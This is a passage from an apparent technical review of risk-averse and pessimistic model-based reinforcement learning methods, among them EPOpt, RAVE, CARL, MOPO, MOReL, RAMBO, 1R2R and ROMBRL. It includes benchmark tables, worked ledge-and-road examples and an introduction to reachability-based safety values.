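The update in step 5 is a policy gradient, which makes actions more probable if they led to a better return than a baseline predicted and less probable if they led to a worse one. EPOpt fits the baseline only to the retained rollouts, because nearly all of them would fall short of a baseline fitted to all 240. Without a baseline, performance dropped quickly once ε was below 1.

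After many iterations, the agent runs the policy in the real environment and uses the recorded transitions to refit the distribution over parameters. The program draws a large set of candidate parameters and weights each candidate by the probability of the recorded transitions under it, times its prior probability, divided by the probability of drawing it. It then fits a new Gaussian to the weighted candidates, and training resumes with simulators drawn from this Gaussian.

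EPOpt's models are physics simulators with fixed equations of motion and a few unknown parameters, which the data narrow down. Rajeswaran and colleagues named replacing the simulator with learned neural networks as an eventual goal.

The algorithm differs slightly from the objective in the paper. The objective is CVaR over models, with each model scored by its average return. The algorithm ranks single rollouts, so an unlucky run in a harmless simulator can rank as low as a typical run in a bad one. In the five-model ledge example, the 40% CVaR was 3.4 over models and 2.3 over single trips, and EPOpt's batches would estimate the second number. The difference probably matters little for the hopper, whose return in any one simulator varies mainly with its starting position.

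### Why training begins with every rollout

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable if they used a small ε from the beginning. An untrained hopper falls over in most rollouts. The few in which it happens to hop have the highest returns, so step 4 discards them and the policy learns only from failures. The researchers therefore set ε = 1, which keeps every rollout, for the first 100 of 200 iterations, then switched to the target value.

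### What the hopper learned

The first test varied only the torso mass. Policies trained at a single mass (3, 6 or 9) became unstable when the mass differed even slightly, and the hopper fell. The EPOpt policy with ε = 0.1 succeeded almost uniformly across the whole range of masses, with almost no loss of return.

The second test varied all four parameters and measured returns over a grid of simulators:

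| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| ε = 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Training on many simulators nearly doubles the mean, without any risk aversion. Setting ε to 0.1 then doubles the 10th percentile and lowers the mean by 5%, which is a worthwhile trade. Milder risk aversion is not worthwhile, since at ε = 0.5 the 5th and 10th percentiles are both worse than at ε = 1. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the mean by another 6% and barely changes the 5th percentile. Each update at that setting uses 12 rollouts, so noise may be cancelling the benefit of the stricter objective.

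On half-cheetah, the policy trained on the worst tenth also performed well throughout the range of simulators.

To test how a policy handles effects missing from the ensemble, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator and varied only the other three parameters. The resulting hopper still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training included different masses. Some modelling errors evidently have similar effects, so training with varied friction helps the policy handle an unexpected mass. The result covers only one missing parameter on one robot, and a heavier torso is a mild change compared with, say, a broken joint.

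In the last test, the true mass and friction were far from the values that the initial distribution favoured. With the distribution refitted after each real episode, the hopper could keep moving without falling after 5 episodes and had a good policy after 11. Training from scratch with Trust Region Policy Optimization, the model-free algorithm that EPOpt uses for its updates, would need more than 20,000 episodes. However, the "real" environment was another simulator of the same form, so correct parameters existed and the method only had to find them.

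### Lowering the value targets

A neural model fitted from scratch has no short list of physical parameters to vary, but an ensemble of networks can supply the different predictions. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion*, used one to make an agent's value estimates more pessimistic. Their method, Risk Averse Value Expansion (RAVE), starts from a recorded transition and runs the policy a few steps further inside the learned model. Adding up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the last state gives a target for training the value function. RAVE repeats this with different combinations of dynamics, reward and value networks, and sets the target to

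mean of the estimates − k × their standard deviation

The paper writes the multiplier k as α, but it is not a risk level. The networks output distributions and RAVE samples from them, so the spread includes both randomness in the environment and uncertainty about its dynamics. If the estimates follow a Gaussian, k = 2 is equivalent to CVaR at a risk level of about 0.06, and k = 0.5 at about 0.7.

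For other distributions the two can disagree widely, because outcomes far above the mean also raise the standard deviation. Suppose one action always returns 5 and another returns 5 or 15 with equal probability. The second has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, so at k = 2 it scores 0. The agent prefers the first, which scores 5, although the second never does worse. CVaR would never score the second action below the first.

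With a constant k of 2, learning on the hopper was stable, but returns stayed low because the agent explored too little. With k = 0.5, returns fluctuated. Zhou and colleagues therefore let k vary with the state and action, from zero where the model predicts badly up to its full value where it predicts well. Returns then rose quickly and remained stable. This scheme is the reverse of the Bayesian backups, which become less cautious as data accumulate. A RAVE agent is least cautious where its model is worst, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be expensive on a real robot.

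Zhou and colleagues used RAVE to win a 2019 competition to control a simulated human body. Their submitted agent fell in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 15% for an earlier agent trained with a model-free method. Caution does not explain all of this improvement, because on the hopper, RAVE with k = 0 (no caution) already beat its closest predecessor, whose networks do not model randomness. RAVE took 24% longer to train than that predecessor.

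### Planning on the worst half

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) uses the percentile in a planner instead of a training algorithm. Its method, CARL, first fits an ensemble to data from many practice environments, such as simulated cars of different widths. The agent never observes the width, so the ensemble has to represent it as uncertainty. The agent then moves to a new environment, usually outside the practice range, where a disaster ends the episode.

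CARL simulates a set of particles for each candidate action sequence, as PETS does, but averages the predicted rewards of only the worst half. This average is the CVaR at α = 0.5. The paper's caution parameter γ is the percentage of particles CARL discards, so a higher γ means more caution. As new data arrive, CARL updates the ensemble and the spread of its predictions narrows.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a second version that keeps the ordinary average but subtracts a very large penalty for predicted disasters. Each network has an extra output, trained on labelled examples, that estimates the probability of disaster at each step. The penalty is proportional to the share of networks whose estimate is above 0.5.

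The penalty version worked better than the percentile version. When half-cheetah had to run with a newly disabled joint, the penalty version reached a reward of about 1,400 after ten episodes, compared with nearly 1,200 for a planner with no caution and 750 for the percentile version. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, the percentile version dropped them more often than the incautious planner at every ball size, while the penalty version dropped them less often. Both cautious versions beat all the alternatives only on a cart that balances an unusually long pole, where they delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

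Zhang and colleagues conclude that pessimism about reward isn't enough to keep the half-cheetah's head off the ground. This may be because a disaster did not end the episode during practice, so the predicted rewards did not necessarily include everything the agent loses when a disaster does end it. Optimising a percentile of those rewards can't protect against losses they leave out. In the ball task, the reward included the penalty for a drop, but the planner used three deterministic networks, which give few distinct predictions from which to take a percentile.

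The version with the penalty needs someone to label disasters in advance, and it can also make the policy too cautious. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, the simulated car often did not take the corner and sometimes hit other road boundaries instead.

### Avoiding noise and seeking ignorance

RAVE and CARL treat all spread as bad. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, a paper first published under another title in 2022, separate the two kinds of uncertainty and give them opposite signs. Noise in the environment adds to the cost of a plan, and ignorance reduces it, because visiting a poorly understood state produces useful data. To score a plan, their planner computes

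average task cost + w₁ × noise − w₂ × disagreement + safety penalty

The program simulates particles through an ensemble of five networks. The noise term comes from averaging the variances that the networks output along the particles' paths. To compute the disagreement term, the program also runs each network forward on its mean predictions and measures how much the outputs differ between networks. Both terms are standard deviations, summed over the planning horizon. The safety penalty applies if the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a chosen limit.

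Vlastelica and colleagues tested their planner in a maze where three bridges cross a pool of lava. The shortest bridge has random gusts of wind, a longer one has no walls, and the longest has walls. During data collection, PETS found one route and stopped exploring, while the new planner explored much more of the maze because it was rewarded for disagreement. Both planners were then given the same well-trained model. PETS reached the goal in only 58% of 50 runs, because it sometimes judged the windy bridge passable. With the noise penalty, success rose to 96%. Larger penalties made the agent move slowly and earn less reward.

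PETS detects a deadly gust only if one of its particles happens to include it. The noise penalty doesn't depend on sampling the gust, because the network outputs the variance directly. But the penalty also makes the planner avoid harmless noise. It penalises a wind that pushes a robot around an empty field as much as one that pushes it towards lava. Vlastelica and colleagues accept this, arguing that noisy regions are hard to control and that the penalty stays valid if the task changes.

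On a half-cheetah whose simulator adds noise at high speed, combining models learned from scratch with the noise penalty gave higher returns sooner. In two further tasks, the planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model. A robot arm learned to slide a box along the table until the box left the noisy area, and dropped it in under 20% of attempts. A four-legged robot almost always avoided a fragile object, but reached its target positions less accurately.

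### What a batch can miss

In the ledge example, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1. With ten rollouts, the worst 10% is a single rollout. A fall has a 1% probability, so it appears in only about 10% of batches. The estimate is −100 in those batches and 10 in the rest. The estimates average about −0.5, which is close to the true value, but each one is far from it.

EPOpt's batch of 240 rollouts would include at least one fall 91% of the time. The estimate of the ledge's CVaR would still be rough, with a standard deviation of about 7, because a batch may contain one fall or four. The road has a CVaR of 4, yet the ledge would look better than the road in about 31% of batches.

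Noise in the estimate matters less in training than in planning. A training algorithm takes small steps over hundreds of batches, so much of the noise averages out. A planner acts on each batch immediately, so a noisy estimate may put the robot on the ledge before the planner draws new particles at the next step.

Discarding rollouts also makes training less sample-efficient. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, only about εN of N rollouts contribute to a CVaR gradient. To base each update on 240 rollouts at ε = 0.05, EPOpt would have to simulate 4,800.

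Training on only the worst rollouts also discards the successful ones. The standard CVaR gradient weights each retained rollout by its return minus the VaR. This weight is never positive, so the agent can learn only from failures. If all the retained rollouts failed equally badly, every weight is zero and learning stops. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, ignoring successful strategies traps the policy at a local optimum. One of their remedies is to start with little risk aversion and increase it gradually, much as EPOpt does.

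### Using every rollout

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep all the rollouts but lower any return above a cap C to C. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the best policy, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. For the ledge and the road at α = 0.05, the right cap is 4. The ledge then averages 0.99 × 4 − 1 = 2.96 and the road averages 4, so the robot takes the road, using every trip to decide. This is close to Bäuerle and Ott's target, since capping a return at C is the same as subtracting the shortfall from C.

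Nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance, so the program sets the cap to the current policy's VaR, smoothed over past updates, and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. The minimum keeps a policy that does nothing from scoring as well as any other.

In a maze where the short route passes a guard who sometimes imposes a large penalty, the method found the safe detour in all six training runs at α = 0.05. Proximal Policy Optimization applied only to the worst rollouts found the detour in two of six runs, settled on the short route in one, and never learned to reach the goal in the other three. The plain CVaR gradient never reached the goal.

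The result depends on the minimum cap. In the mazes, setting it to the theoretically correct value gave the worst results, because the policy settled on the short route before it found the long one. In a lunar landing task, Mead and colleagues needed a trained risk-neutral policy to choose the minimum, which took 400,000 extra steps.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, replace part of the CVaR objective with the average of all the VaRs up to α. CVaR is defined as this average, so the objective is mathematically unchanged. But VaR has a valid step-by-step decomposition, so the program can learn it from every transition. To estimate the 5% quantile, the program raises its estimate by 0.05 of a step when an outcome is above the estimate and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when an outcome is below. Every outcome, good or bad, moves the estimate,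 which settles where 5% of outcomes fall below it. In their experiments, this method needed substantially fewer samples than the plain CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed earlier remedies.

### Producing more bad rollouts

Greenberg and colleagues take the opposite approach and simulate fewer good rollouts by sampling difficult conditions more often than they would naturally occur. This requires control over the environment's randomness. A designer rarely has that control in the real world but has it in a simulator such as EPOpt's, where the program picks the mass and friction for each rollout.

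*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) does something similar with a learned diffusion model, which generates a whole rollout at once by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the method nudges the predicted states in the direction that lowers the return, according to a second network trained to predict returns. It limits the nudges so that no rollout should become more than 1/α times as likely as before, the same cap as in the dual form of CVaR. The policy then trains on all the resulting rollouts.

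They compared the method, AD-RRL, with PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it extends, and with a model-free method that constrains CVaR. These are average returns after 1.5 million steps, under the same physics as in training:

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3280 | 4126 | 4358 |
| PolyGRAD | 3347 | 3879 | 3489 |
| Model-free with CVaR constraint | 2596 | 2173 | 2164 |

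With risk aversion, the average return was only slightly lower on the hopper and was higher on the other two robots, although the half-cheetah difference is within the margin of error. AD-RRL also did best in most tests with altered mass, friction or gravity. Its returns fell when the changes were extreme, which Foffano and colleagues attribute to the model generating rollouts that are difficult but still plausible under the original physics. All the scores are averages, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were. The method also replaces the true worst fraction with a smooth approximation and relies on the return network to identify which direction lowers the return.

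*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of estimating the CVaR of a fixed policy in a simulator that can restart from any state. It uses part of the sampling budget for a uniform pilot, calculates which states and actions contribute most to the uncertainty of the CVaR estimate, and concentrates the remaining samples on them. To first order, its error matches that of a method given the best allocation in advance, even when the pilot samples count towards the budget. But if a short pilot misses a rare and serious outcome, the method underestimates the importance of the state and action that lead to it and samples them too little.

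## Pessimism when no new data can be collected

An agent that keeps collecting data from the real environment will discover many of its model's errors, because a policy that relies on an error gets less reward there than the model predicted. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't make this check, because it has to produce a finished policy from a fixed dataset of transitions collected under an earlier "behaviour policy". This setting suits hospitals and factories, which often have large records but can't let an untrained policy experiment.

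Suppose a robot took the road on every recorded trip, and its model wrongly predicts that the ledge always returns 10. The robot will choose the ledge, and no new data will correct the model before the robot is in use. This is model exploitation again. An optimiser with a fixed dataset is especially prone to it because the action with the highest predicted return will often be one without data.

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, as many model-free methods do. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, argue for more freedom because the behaviour policy may have been poor and the new task may differ from the recorded one. Their method lets the policy move away from the recorded data but penalises it for doing so.

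### Penalising uncertainty

MOPO trains the policy inside the learned model with a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula comes from a bound on the error in a predicted return. That error is the sum of the errors from each imagined step, each equal to γ times the difference between the next state's average true value under the predicted distribution and under the real one. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, no value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in size, so each step's error is at most γ r_max/(1 − γ) times the L1 distance between the two distributions. If u is never below that distance and λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ), the policy's true average return is at least its return in the penalised model.

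This theoretical penalty is very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99, so an L1 error of only 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. The true error is also unknown, so in practice MOPO replaces it with the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an ensemble, as *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes, and the designer tunes λ. The guarantee then no longer strictly holds, because the networks can predict a small standard deviation where their error is large.

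Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard boundary instead. They label each combination of state and action as known or unknown. An unknown action leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives −κ at every step. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version measures the distance between every two networks' predictions and labels the action unknown if the largest distance exceeds a threshold:

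next state = HALT if max over i, j of ‖s′ᵢ − s′ⱼ‖ > threshold; otherwise a sample from the model

MOPO and MOReL can choose opposite actions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot can stay in a familiar area where it earns a reward of 1 per step, for a value of 10. It can also cross to another familiar area, where it would earn 2 per step, by taking one unfamiliar step with a reward of 1. If MOPO's penalty for that step is 3, crossing is worth 1 − 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 16, so the robot crosses. In MOReL with κ = 2, crossing is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, so the robot stays. Crossing is the better choice if the model correctly predicts where the step leads, but it could be disastrous if the prediction is wrong.

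Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data and a good planner, MOReL's policy falls short of the best policy by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this limit is about 1.3 if that happens at step 500. If it happens at step 10, the limit is about 181, which guarantees almost nothing because returns can only range from −100 to 100.

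MOReL's published experiments may not test the method exactly as its paper describes it. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that MOReL's code has no HALT state and that its penalty differs significantly from the paper's. Later methods still use the idea of ending rollouts early. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends them in an absorbing state similar to HALT, with a reward of zero, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines MOReL's early termination with MOPO's penalty in one framework.

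### Training the model as an adversary

Both methods depend on a good estimate of uncertainty, which neural networks do not reliably provide. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid the estimate by changing the model itself. Their method, RAMBO, looks for the policy with the best average return under the worst model that still fits the data. It trains the model to minimise

λ V^π − average over the data of log P(s′, r | s, a)

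The first term is the current policy's value inside the model, and the second penalises the model for giving low probability to recorded transitions. The second term keeps the model's predictions close to the data where there are many recorded transitions, but where there are none, training can make the predictions as bad for the policy as possible.

The ledge shows how the balance depends on the data. Suppose the current policy always takes the ledge, 1% of recorded ledge trips ended in a fall, and λ is 0.0003, one of RAMBO's settings. Ignoring the rescaling that RAMBO applies to values, the loss is lowest at these probabilities of a fall:

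| Share of the dataset from the ledge | Fall probability in the adversarial model | Value of the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0103 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 0.0148 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 0.70 | −67 |
| 0% | 1 | −100 |

RAMBO first fits an ensemble of Gaussian networks in the usual way, then alternates between two updates. The first simulates rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states and improves the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions. The second continues to fit the model to the data, but also adjusts it with a policy gradient that lowers the return instead of raising it. This makes a simulated next state less probable if r + γV(s′) is above the average for that action, and more probable if it is below.

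Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training it, and "medium-expert" mixes its data with an expert's. CQL is a model-free method that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions. These are averages over the hopper, half-cheetah and walker:

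| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 14.6 | 39.1 | 58.9 | 25.2 |
| MOReL | 38.8 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 85.9 |
| RAMBO | 24.4 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 |
| CQL | 9.6 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 102.3 |

RAMBO averaged 68.9 over all twelve datasets, and 57.9 without the adversarial updates. However, it did badly in mazes, scoring 67 in total over six tasks, against 378 for the best model-free method. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies are too aggressive in mazes and hit the walls.

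They also chose RAMBO's settings by testing three combinations in the real environment, which an offline designer can't do. Choosing them from signals available during training instead lowered the average to 65.5. *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that slight changes to the settings can make RAMBO severely underestimate values and its model updates grow uncontrollably.

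### Why these penalties leave luck alone

A penalty on model error disappears when the model is right, however dangerous the environment is. If the records are enough to establish that the ledge has a 1% chance of a fall, MOPO's ideal u is zero, so the ledge keeps its average of 8.9 and the robot chooses it over the road. MOReL and RAMBO lead to the same choice, because MOReL labels the ledge as known and RAMBO's data term keeps its model close to the true 1%. All three methods account for uncertainty about the model, but they still maximise an average return.

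In practice, MOPO's penalty uses the standard deviation that a network predicts, which includes the randomness of the environment. MOPO can therefore avoid some noisy actions, but its penalty, like that of Vlastelica and colleagues, does not distinguish harmless noise from dangerous noise.

### One measure for both uncertainties

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, apply a risk measure to the value of the next state instead. Their algorithm, 1R2R, treats all the networks in an ensemble as equally likely to be right and pools their predictions into one distribution. It then uses the iterated CVaR backup:

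V(s) = r(s, a) + γ CVaR_α V(s′), with s′ drawn from the pooled distribution

The pooled distribution is wide if each network predicts noise, and also if the networks disagree. A low percentile therefore penalises both, as long as the variation affects the value. 1R2R works as follows:

1. Train seven Gaussian networks on the dataset and keep the five that predict held-out transitions best.
2. Pick a recorded state as the start of a rollout, and let the current policy choose an action.
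3. Draw ten candidate next states from the pooled distribution.
4. Score each candidate with the current value function and sort them.
5. Give each of the worst candidates a probability of 1/(10α), until the probabilities add up to 1. The best candidates get zero.
6. Draw the next state with these new probabilities, and store the transition.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 from the new state until the rollout has one or five steps.
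8. After a batch of rollouts, update the policy and value function on equal amounts of recorded and imagined data, then return to step 2.

At α = 0.7, for example, the seven worst candidates each get a probability of 1/7 and the three best are discarded. An ordinary learning algorithm then learns a cautious value by averaging over the resampled transitions, so step 8 needs no special treatment of risk.

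In the five-model example, the pooled chance of a fall is 0.028, so the ledge averages 6.92 and the road 5.8. Resampling at α = 0.7 raises the chance of a fall to about 0.04 and the chance of a delay on the road from 0.1 to about 0.14. The ledge is then worth 5.6 and the road 5.7, so the robot takes the road. If more data showed that the chance of a fall was 0.01, the ledge would be worth 8.4 after resampling and the robot would take it. If the data showed that it was 0.028, the robot would stay on the road, because 1R2R treats risk from ignorance and risk from luck the same way.

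For Gaussian predictions, Rigter and colleagues derive the size of the penalty. If the networks' means have standard deviation σ_E, each network predicts noise with standard deviation σ_A, and the value changes by K for each unit of change in the next state, then

CVaR_α V(s′) = average value − c_α |K| √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

where c_α is 0.80 at α = 0.5. With K = 1, σ_E = 4 and σ_A = 3, the penalty is 4.0. Enough data to remove all disagreement would lower it to 2.4, and the rest is caution about luck. The factor K is missing from MOPO's penalty. It makes noise cheap in an open field and expensive beside a drop, provided that the learned value function knows about the drop.

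### What 1R2R achieved

The standard D4RL robot tasks have deterministic dynamics, so risk aversion matters there only as protection against model errors. 1R2R beat most baselines and was competitive with the strongest. Without resampling, its score on the hopper medium-replay dataset dropped from 93 to 55, and training diverged on several other datasets.

In two further tasks, the environment itself is random. In the first, the agent must exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline, while the rate fluctuates. Waiting for a better rate gives a higher return on average but risks a poor one. In the second, the agent chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. Rigter and colleagues measured the average return and the static CVaR at α = 0.1, which is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. CODAC and ORAAC are earlier risk-averse offline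 methods without a dynamics model, and TD3+BC is a model-free method that stays close to the recorded actions.

| Method | Currency: CVaR | Currency: average | HIV: CVaR | HIV: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without resampling | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
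| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 41.7 | 89.4 | 27.2 | 63.5 |
| TD3+BC | 27.0 | 100.4 | 35.8 | 70.5 |

On the currency task, resampling, which makes the policy cautious about chance outcomes, doubles the CVaR and lowers the average by a fifth. RAMBO has nearly the best average but a poor CVaR, as one would expect from a method that is cautious only about errors in the learned model. MOPO's CVaR looks respectable but varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 22. On the HIV task, RAMBO does about as well as 1R2R on both measures, so most of the difficulty there seems to be avoiding model errors.

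Rigter and colleagues also added random gusts to the hopper and the walker, at two strengths. The table averages over the four combinations, with the CVaR first and the average return in brackets:

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 31.2 (62.8) | 42.9 (84.0) | 36.6 (67.6) |
| CODAC | 32.4 (57.6) | 34.4 (61.0) | 36.5 (84.4) |
| RAMBO | 25.5 (54.7) | 36.2 (67.4) | 25.6 (55.3) |
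| CQL | 36.8 (64.6) | 31.5 (68.7) | 58.9 (98.4) |
| TD3+BC | 35.5 (58.4) | 29.6 (54.6) | 58.5 (97.8) |

The paper describes 1R2R as the best method for CVaR on both the medium and the medium-replay data. On these averages, it is best only on medium-replay, where the data are most varied. CQL, which has no explicit risk aversion, has the better CVaR on the other two types of data. A policy that performs well in general can do better in its worst episodes than a cautious policy that performs poorly.

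1R2R also optimises a different quantity from the one it is scored on. It applies CVaR at every step, and the experiments used α = 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, chosen by testing in the real environment. Even at α = 0.9, the reweighting compounds, so a path can get up to 194 times its original weight over 50 steps. No simple rule gives the per-step α that corresponds to the worst tenth of episodes.

1R2R does not resample the recorded half of its training data, which makes the policy less cautious. But training on imagined data alone was much worse. On the walker with strong gusts and medium-replay data, the CVaR dropped from 46.0 to 1.8. Rigter and colleagues suspect the models were inaccurate, since a Gaussian can't represent two separate outcomes, such as staying upright or falling. Using more networks or more candidates didn't reliably help.

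### A policy that anticipates the adversary

RAMBO's alternating updates treat the model as fixed while the policy improves, although the model is about to change in response. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. Like RAMBO, their algorithm, ROMBRL, maximises the average return under the worst model in an uncertainty set. This set, Φ, contains every model whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fitted model, averaged over the recorded states and actions, is at most ε. Chen and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will respond. The policy leads and the model follows. After fitting the model to the data, each iteration has four steps:

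1. Simulate short rollouts with the current policy and model.
2. Change the policy to increase its return, with a correction for how the model will respond.
3. Change the model to decrease the policy's return plus a multiplier times the divergence.
4. Raise the multiplier if the average divergence exceeds ε, and lower it otherwise.

RAMBO keeps the weight between its two objectives constant, whereas step 4 adjusts it to hold the model near the boundary of Φ. The correction in step 2 accounts for changes in both the model and the multiplier. It would be zero if the model were exactly the worst case for the current policy, because a small change in the policy would then have no first-order effect through the model's response. The correction matters in practice because the model is always still adjusting to the changing policy.

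The model has to learn much faster than the policy for this to work. When the policy's learning rate was at least as high as the model's, the score on one hopper dataset fell to about 3. The correction also requires second derivatives, which Chen and colleagues approximate with little computation. Each training epoch took 32 milliseconds, compared with 28 for RAMBO and 18 for MOBILE, a leading model-based method that penalises uncertainty.

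The main test added noise to the robots' movements after training, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of each change in state. Scores are averages over nine D4RL datasets. EDAC is a leading model-free method.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL scores three points lower than MOBILE without noise and eight points higher with noise. The baselines' scores without noise come from a public code repository, so part of their decline under noise may reflect differences between training runs. With three random-policy datasets included, ROMBRL averages 77.7 under noise, MOBILE 70.7 and RAMBO 55.8.

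Chen and colleagues also simulated a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, using networks trained on data from a real one. The policy had to make three properties of the plasma follow a target. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL and 167.6 for RAMBO. However, EDAC was more accurate than ROMBRL on one of the properties.

In a comparison on one walker dataset, alternating updates did worst. Anticipating only the model's response helped slightly, and anticipating the multiplier as well helped much more. A small ε was enough for mild noise, but stronger noise required a larger one, so a designer still has to guess how far the real environment will differ from the data.

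ROMBRL maximises average return under the worst model, so it is still risk-neutral about chance outcomes within that model. The scores are also averages, so they show that noise rarely lowers typical performance but not how bad the worst episodes are.

### When the data already contain good behaviour

Pessimism about a model is least useful when the dataset includes an expert's actions, because the agent can copy them. On the hopper's medium-expert data, imitating the recorded actions scores 111.9, while RAMBO scores 83.3 and MOPO 3.3. 1R2R has the same weakness in the gusty tasks, where its CVaR on medium-expert data is 22 points below CQL's.

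The chemotherapy paper reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in the dataset, although in theory its penalty should be small near the recorded actions and allow only safe improvements on them. A model-based policy has to rediscover the expert's behaviour inside an imperfect model, which may also undervalue that behaviour, whereas imitation needs no dynamics model and so isn't harmed by model errors. Rigter and colleagues accept this weakness in RAMBO because, they argue, copying the best 10% of recorded episodes works better on such data than offline reinforcement learning does.

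ROMBRL largely avoids the loss. Under noise, it averages 103.8 on the three medium-expert datasets, compared with 62.1 for RAMBO. But CQL reaches 102.4 without a dynamics model, so ROMBRL's more elaborate training improves little on CQL on these datasets.

Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change what the adversary minimises. Their method, ARMOR, looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a reference policy, which can be the one that recorded the data:

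max over π of min over P of ( E[G | π, P] − E[G | π_ref, P] )

Suppose the reference policy is worth 5 under one plausible model and 9 under another, and an alternative is worth 6 under both. Maximising the worst-case return selects the alternative, whose worst case is 6 rather than 5. ARMOR instead scores a policy by its worst-case improvement over the reference policy, comparing both under the same model. The alternative's improvement is 1 or −3, so it scores −3. The reference policy always scores 0, so the agent keeps it. This protects good recorded behaviour, but the agent might get a return of 5 when the alternative is worth 6 under either model.

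## Safety values computed against a trained adversary

A cautious planner that optimises total reward avoids failures only if the reward penalises them enough. A safety value function instead measures, independently of reward, how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Another policy can then pursue the reward as long as this value stays positive.

### The closest approach to failure

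The designer starts with a margin function, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. For a vehicle near a wall, the margin could be the distance to the wall. The safety value of a path is the lowest margin anywhere along it, and the agent looks for the path on which that minimum is highest:

V(z) = min( margin(z), max over a of V(z′) )

This backup comes from reachability analysis, a part of control theory for working out which states a controller can keep a system away from. If a vehicle is 2 metres from a wall and would stop 0.5 metres short of it by braking now, its safety value is 0.5. On ice, it would hit the wall even if it braked now, so its safety value is negative although its margin is still 2.

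A path's safety value is its smallest margin over time, so later successes cannot cancel a failure as they can in a sum of rewards. If one path has margins of 5, 5, −1, 5 and 5, and another has a margin of 3 at all five steps, the first has the higher total, 19 compared with 15. But its safety value is −1, while the second path's is 3.

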